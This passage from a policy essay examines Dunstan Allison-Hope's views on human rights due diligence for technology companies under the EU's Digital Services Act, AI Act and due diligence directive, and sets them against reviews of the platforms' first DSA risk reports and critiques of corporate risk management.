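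The authors' last concern is about the Global Majority, the regions outside Europe and North America where most people live. The risks of AI may be greatest there, but the legal duties to consult are mostly elsewhere, so companies may spend their limited time and money in Brussels. The authors call this a possibility and give no figures. A legal duty might also lead a company to hire specialists who then work on other regions. Still, the DSA covers only risks within the EU, which gives companies an incentive to focus there.

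### Risks that move between companies

Almost all of Allison-Hope's assessments looked at a single company, but some harms involve several. For example, an adult who intends to abuse a child may approach the child on a social network and then move the conversation to a private messaging service. The social network can see a friendly first contact, while the messaging service, if it uses encryption, can see only that two accounts are in touch. Each company could honestly rate the risk as low on the evidence it has.

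Allison-Hope and colleagues therefore want companies to assess and reduce such risks together. Some already share warning signs through the Tech Coalition, which works against child sexual abuse, and the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. Allison-Hope has carried out human rights assessments for both. Sharing can also spread mistakes, because one company's false alarm may lead several others to close an innocent person's accounts.

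Companies also differ in what they know and what they can do. Allison-Hope notes that a telecoms company may have hundreds of staff in a country but no view of online content, while a social network can see the content but may have no staff there. A social network can remove one harmful post, but an app store might have to remove the whole app to deal with the same post. Assessing the app store alone could put pressure on it to remove the app.

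The DSA requires only about twenty of the largest services to do risk assessments, which the 2025 paper suggests could give a partial view. It found that some of the most helpful analyses of the first reports treated the platforms as a group instead of identifying which had done best.

Article 35 of the Digital Services Act requires the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, to publish a yearly report with the Commission on the most prominent and recurrent risks and on good ways to reduce them. The report can show that many platforms face the same problem, but it is less suited to tracing how a risk moves between services, because much of its material comes from assessments that each cover one service. The Board can use other sources, but small services don't have to file these assessments.

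Small companies are one of Allison-Hope's biggest worries. They sell much of the world's spyware and software for monitoring workers, and they attract far less scrutiny than Google or Meta. He writes that police forces have bought surveillance services from companies that Meta had banned. He wonders what he has achieved when he persuades a large company to refuse a sale and a small one supplies the same product.

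### Recommender systems and deciding not to launch

In ordinary risk management, a company identifies a risk, chooses a remedy and tracks whether it works. Allison-Hope and colleagues think this often fails for AI and online platforms. Their best example is the recommender system, the algorithm that chooses what each user sees next. The DSA treats recommender systems as a source of risk because they can spread a harmful post to millions of people. But a platform can also use them to reduce harm, for example by ranking a post promoting a false cancer cure below reliable medical advice. This restricts speech less than deleting the post would, because people can still find it.

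The recommender is both a cause of risk and a remedy. If the platform switched it off, the false cure might spread less, but the platform would lose its mildest way of dealing with the remaining posts. The assessor has to ask how the recommender ranks posts, and for whom, before deciding whether it raises or lowers the risk.

Other remedies stop working when abusers adapt, or suit one country and not another. The authors conclude that a company cannot assume every risk has a known and lasting remedy. If a company sometimes finds no adequate remedy, its assessment must be able to end with a decision not to launch. Article 27 requires a deployer to describe the risks, the oversight and the complaint procedure, but does not require it to decide whether to use the system at all.

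The authors also concede that when one AI company withholds a system, another may release something similar. Under the UNGPs, each company is still responsible for its own part in a harm, whatever its competitors do. But the availability of alternatives limits how much one company's refusal can protect people. Where many companies could supply the same harmful product, a legal ban will do more to protect people than any company's assessment, and the AI Act already bans emotion recognition in schools.

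## Whether legal duties change what companies do

### The letter and the spirit of a law

Allison-Hope is optimistic about the new laws because companies can comply with them in many ways, and he thinks human rights staff can influence which one a company chooses. For example, a company required to consult outsiders could hold one meeting after making its decision and file the minutes, or it could talk to affected people early enough to change the plan. Both might satisfy the law's wording, but only the second serves its purpose. He makes the same distinction for due diligence, which he says should look for every risk, including those the company handles badly.

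He wants human rights staff to work with the lawyers, accountants and compliance officers who now run much of this work, and to keep them focused on what the law is for. He was already making the case for compliance in late 2023, when the topics listed for BSR's recorded interview *Human Rights and the Future of Compliance with Dunstan Allison-Hope* (2023) included why compliance "deserves its moment in the sun". In the 2024 paper he defends "box checking", usually an insult in his field, because the field itself created many of the boxes. He supports ticking a box if it means that a company has completed a human rights assessment.

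He admits this may seem naive. He says he has seen plenty of evidence of companies working this way but describes none, and some of his own stories suggest the opposite. He has sat in meetings where the instruction was to "achieve a C-minus", and he has heard company leaders describe talking to outsiders as a game of "whack-a-mole". Human rights staff in such a company may understand the law's purpose but have no power to act on it.

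Álvarez Ugarte (2024) argues in *From Soft Law to Hard Law* that human rights teams are rarely the most powerful in a firm, and that companies don't treat human rights as they treat competition or securities law. He is deputy director of CELE and one of the scholars who criticised the DSA's risk categories. He hoped that human rights impact assessments might finally get "teeth" if companies used them to comply with the DSA. He also suggests that assessors imitate courts by examining what a company did in a real event. His example is BSR's study of Meta's conduct during the Israeli-Palestinian crisis of May 2021, which was one of Allison-Hope's projects.

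CELE's later essay on the "bleak future" of HRIAs is much more pessimistic about the same development. A mistake in a voluntary assessment brings bad publicity at worst, while a failure under the DSA can cost millions. A company with two teams doing similar work has good reason to merge them, and the merged team will probably follow the legal team's priorities. The essay cites the legal scholar Daphne Keller, who points out that compliance teams like to play it safe by doing more than the law requires. This caution adds a little expense under tax or anti-corruption rules, but it leads companies to remove lawful speech when the rules cover what people may post.

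Allison-Hope's partial answer is that he has seen large law, accounting and consulting firms greatly improve human rights assessments, because they know how to write clear statements of risk and test whether safeguards work. He also thinks that if lawyers and accountants take on more of the compliance work, human rights staff will have more time for strategy. He adds the condition that the assessment must keep its original purpose, but doesn't say who would make sure of that. He doesn't directly answer Keller's point about speech, though one of his warnings to lawmakers is close to it.

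### Advice to lawmakers

That warning is about rules that make social media companies remove banned posts within a set average time. Such rules reward companies for dealing with the easy cases and for removing too much. Suppose the limit is 24 hours and a platform receives 100 valid reports. If it removes 90 obvious pieces of spam in an hour each, it can leave ten coded threats online for nine days and still average 22.5 hours. A moderator who is unsure about a post can also save time by deleting it without checking the context.

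Allison-Hope thinks lawmakers make such mistakes because they don't listen enough to people who try to change companies from inside. He wants them to stay close to the UNGPs and keep rules short. His worst example is the 1,700 pages of guidance that Ofcom, the British communications regulator, issued for the UK's Online Safety Act. He argues that long rules shift attention from the harm to the meaning of individual paragraphs, and that small companies have nobody to read them. He prefers the model of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures, which organised climate reporting under four headings: governance, strategy, risk and metrics.

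Allison-Hope and colleagues add that a duty to assess and reduce risks should last longer than a rule about one technology, which is another reason to regulate general processes and leave most technical detail to industry standards. The EU drafted the DSA and the AI Act before generative AI became prominent, so both laws concentrate on earlier concerns, such as recommender systems and emotion recognition. For narrower problems, such as recording where an image came from, Allison-Hope and colleagues favour voluntary standards that engineers can update. They make an exception for particular uses that they think the law should ban.

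The DSA's risk articles are already short and general, and the early results are not encouraging. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that, without formal guidance from the Commission, each platform and auditor largely devised its own approach to the first round, and it concluded that platforms are badly placed to develop comparable measures alone. Allison-Hope's advice allows for detailed standards outside the law, but someone has to write them, and companies that expect to score badly have little reason to do so quickly.

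### The "paper chase" and the due diligence directive

Allison-Hope uses "paper chase" to mean a chain of contract clauses. For example, a clothing brand makes its factory promise to respect workers' rights, the factory gets the same promise from its cloth supplier, and so on down the chain. Every company ends up with a signed document, though perhaps nobody has visited a workshop. He saw this happen under the rules on conflict minerals (metals whose sale may fund armed groups) and again with mandatory due diligence. He writes that it doesn't get "remotely close to the core of the problem" in either case.

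In *Risky business?*, Griffin and Fornasari (2025) offer the explanation that brands that demand decent working conditions often also set prices so low, and deadlines so tight, that factories can't provide them. The CSDDD's recitals mention purchasing practices, but none of its articles requires a company to pay suppliers enough to meet the company's standards.

Allison-Hope also thought that the proposed CSDDD followed the UNGPs loosely. He compared it unfavourably with the EU's sustainability reporting standards, which stay close to earlier voluntary standards, but he didn't list the differences. Mieszkowska is more favourable, writing in *The Unintended Consequences of the EU Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* that the directive "broadly follows" the UNGPs. Allison-Hope does not appear to have commented on the final text, and the 2025 paper does not mention it.

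The EU has since cut the directive back:

| | Adopted in 2024 | After the 2025–26 amendments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU companies covered | Over 1,000 employees and €450 million turnover | Over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion turnover |
| Right to sue for damages | EU-wide rule | Depends on national law |
| Climate transition plan | Required | Dropped |
| First companies must comply | July 2027 | July 2029 |

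The European Commission adds that non-EU companies come under the directive if they have a turnover of €1.5 billion inside the EU. Member states must write the rules into national law by 26 July 2028, and fines cannot exceed 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre says the directive's scope has shrunk by 70 per cent, and cites the research group SOMO's count of 2,907 companies still covered. Victims might have struggled even under the original liability rule because, as Griffin and Fornasari point out, they would have had to prove that proper due diligence would have prevented the harm.

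Some of the changes relate to Allison-Hope's complaints. Companies may now concentrate on the areas where harm is most likely and most severe, which is close to the UNGPs' approach. But according to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*, a company may start with its direct business partners where harms in several areas are equally likely or equally severe, and severe labour abuse often happens several tiers further down the supply chain. The Commission is also preparing voluntary model contract clauses. Well-written ones could share duties more fairly, but the paperwork will probably continue.

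For technology companies, the biggest difference between the directive and the UNGPs is that the directive leaves out how customers use products. The UNGPs cover harm directly linked to a company's products, including harm that arises when customers use them. The directive covers a company's own operations, its subsidiaries and its suppliers, but downstream it covers only partners that distribute, transport or store products on the company's behalf. Suppose a company sells facial recognition to a police force that uses it to track protesters. Under the UNGPs, the seller should assess that risk and use its leverage, but the directive does not require the seller to examine what the police do.

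Campaigners anticipated this. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU downstream due diligence must be part of CSDDD to be effective* (2023) describes a policy brief that used state surveillance technology as an example of severe downstream harm. Holly also argued for covering the full value chain in *Will the EU turn a blind eye to human rights impacts*, because harm can occur after a product leaves the company.

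Most of the harms that Allison-Hope has spent his career assessing arise when people use a technology, so the directive largely misses them when it applies to developers. It covers more of them when it applies to large deployers. For example, a supermarket chain above the thresholds that tracks its warehouse workers with AI would have to consider the effects on them, because the tracking is part of its own operations.

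### Audits, assessments and published risks

Allison-Hope distinguishes assessments from audits. An assessment looks ahead for risks, involves the people affected and recommends changes. An audit checks whether a company has met a standard, usually by investigating what it has already done. He supports audits, which catch errors and make data more trustworthy, but he wants them to be the last step. He thinks that if laws rely on them too heavily, companies will "manage to pass the audit" and change little else. A company that aimed only to scrape through could pass, and so could a competitor that examined its own failings closely.

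According to Griffin and Fornasari, auditors don't want to be responsible for deciding what a vague legal term such as "reasonable" means. So they tend to check whether the company followed the required procedure and its own policies, rather than whether those policies are any good.

In the first DSA round, TikTok's assessment highlighted a tool that lets minors and their parents set a daily limit on screen time. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that neither the assessment nor the audit considered whether the tool worked. Documents from a US court case show that TikTok's own teams expected it to have little effect on harmful use. The case supports Allison-Hope's worry about audits but not his belief that assessments have more impact, because the assessment failed in the same way. An auditor instructed to test the tool would have been more useful than either document.

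Allison-Hope bases his proposal for public reporting on financial reporting. Companies listed in the US describe the risks to their business in Item 1A of their annual report, Form 10-K. He hopes that within a decade companies will publish the risks they pose to people in the same format. One of his sample entries is "terrorist and violent extremist content may be available on our social media platforms", which would be followed by a paragraph or two on the possible harm and how it might develop.

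Allison-Hope says companies publish their human rights policies and commitments but rarely their risks. He assumes they fear bad press and don't want to disclose what their competitors don't. The risks in a 10-K attract hardly any coverage, because every company has to publish them. This is a good argument for making disclosure compulsory, since the first company to disclose voluntarily takes all the criticism.

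The EU could have used its reporting law for this, but it has narrowed that law too. *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) limits sustainability reporting to companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover, and lets them omit trade secrets. Under its recitals, revised standards should also favour figures over narrative text where possible. Allison-Hope and colleagues want both figures and narrative, because a figure such as the number of posts removed doesn't show whether a company did well or badly.

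### Three rounds of reports under the Digital Services Act

The DSA reports are the best available test of Allison-Hope's optimism. The Knight-Georgetown Institute calls the first round an important step because major platforms had never reported on how they may contribute to systemic risks in the EU. But it found that the platforms wrote mostly about what users post and neglected the design of their services. Snap wrote seven pages on physical and mental well-being without considering how its Quick Add feature, which recommends adults to minors, might lead to unwanted contact.

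The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society organisation in The Hague, covered the next two rounds as well in *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments*, published in March 2026. It read the 2023, 2024 and 2025 reports for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, concentrating on fundamental rights. It judged them against recommendations it had written with the campaign group Access Now, based on the DSA and on HRIA practice under the UNGPs. ECNL was therefore applying its own guidance, but that guidance is close to what Allison-Hope recommends.

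It found that the later reports were better organised and easier to read, with no meaningful improvement in content. It had five main criticisms:

- Platforms named their criteria for severity and likelihood but didn't show how they applied them to each risk. X sorts risks into three tiers without publishing the thresholds.
- No report covered all the rights in the Charter. TikTok gave fundamental rights as a whole a single rating, "Medium". None of the platforms rigorously examined how their own safeguards, such as automated moderation, affect rights.
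- Evidence was thin. TikTok presented the number of posts it removed proactively as a sign of success, without estimating how many illegal posts it had missed.
- Platforms listed the topics and events of their consultations, but said little about what they had heard or changed.
- They paid too little attention to differences between countries and languages. X had no moderators at all for 13 of the EU's 24 official languages.

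The reports leave much unexplained, including the results of appeals. In the first half of 2025, YouTube reversed 51 per cent of the moderation decisions that users complained about (247,357 of 483,750). TikTok restored about 43 per cent of appealed posts, while reporting that its automated moderation was over 98 per cent accurate. ECNL treats these reversals as a high error rate. TikTok's two figures could both be right, because people mostly appeal when they think they have a good case, so appealed decisions don't represent all decisions. Even so, neither platform's risk assessment discussed the gap, as a serious one would have.

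ECNL's findings also count against two of Allison-Hope's proposals. The first is to supplement private consultations with public events. Many platforms now cite the forum run by the Global Network Initiative and the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, but they don't explain how they responded to the public recommendations civil society made there.

The other proposal is the 10-K format, a common format that would make companies easier to compare. ECNL objects that Facebook's report lists ways the harms of content moderation "can manifest" without saying whether they did. Allison-Hope's sample entry, which uses the phrase "may be available", has the same weakness, so each entry would also need to state what happened in the past year.

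These reviews are better evidence about what companies publish than about what they do. YouTube, for example, says it checked its risks against every article of the Charter, but ECNL could not verify this because YouTube did not publish the details. Neither review measured whether users were harmed less. Allison-Hope has long argued that critics expect too much of reporting. He values it mainly because people should be able to make informed decisions about companies. The DSA reports do badly by that standard too. ECNL doubts that they give outsiders meaningful insight into how platforms reduce risks.

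### Whether risk management favours companies

ECNL wants better guidance and reports, but Griffin and Fornasari think the problem is that the DSA and the CSDDD both describe social harm as a "risk" and leave large companies to manage it. Both laws build on enterprise risk management, which companies developed to protect their own business. Companies use its methods to find an acceptable level of risk, without questioning their own goals.

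Griffin and Fornasari argue that risk assessments treat political questions as matters for experts, and that large companies can afford the most experts. One such question is how much more European shoppers should pay so that garment workers abroad can earn a decent wage, which people disagree about because their interests and values differ. Griffin and Fornasari also argue that risk management encourages companies to present harm as something other people do. They found that Google's and Meta's first DSA reports focused on "bad actors", which fits the Knight-Georgetown Institute's finding that platforms neglected their own design.

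Allison-Hope has not replied to Griffin and Fornasari, and some of their criticisms readily apply to him. He recommends copying risk registers and the 10-K from ordinary business practice. He also wants more human rights expertise, while they regard human rights as another technical language that favours specialists. But the UNGPs address part of their case. They call for companies to rank harms by their effect on people, not on the business, and to consider whether they caused or contributed to a harm, a question missing from Snap's report. Under the 2025 paper's approach, an assessment could also end in a decision not to launch. All of this depends on the company applying the principles honestly to itself.

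Enforcement could make up for that, but Griffin and Fornasari expect it to concentrate on paperwork. The Commission can easily prove that a company failed to file an assessment. Proving that its safeguards were not "reasonable" is harder, because the Commission must show that they fall outside every defensible reading of the law, and must do so against some of the best-funded legal teams in the world. French courts applying a similar 2017 law have mostly checked that companies have a due diligence plan and largely deferred to them on its contents. The first DSA decision on risk assessment also concerned procedure, because TikTok had launched TikTok Lite in the EU without first assessing the risks.

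That case turned out better than their argument suggests. As they acknowledge, Commission officials seem to have used the missing assessment to press TikTok on substantive issues, especially the effects on children's mental health. The app's rewards programme gave users points for activities such as watching videos, and in August 2024 TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU. So a procedural duty did change a product, but only after a regulator that could impose large fines stepped in.
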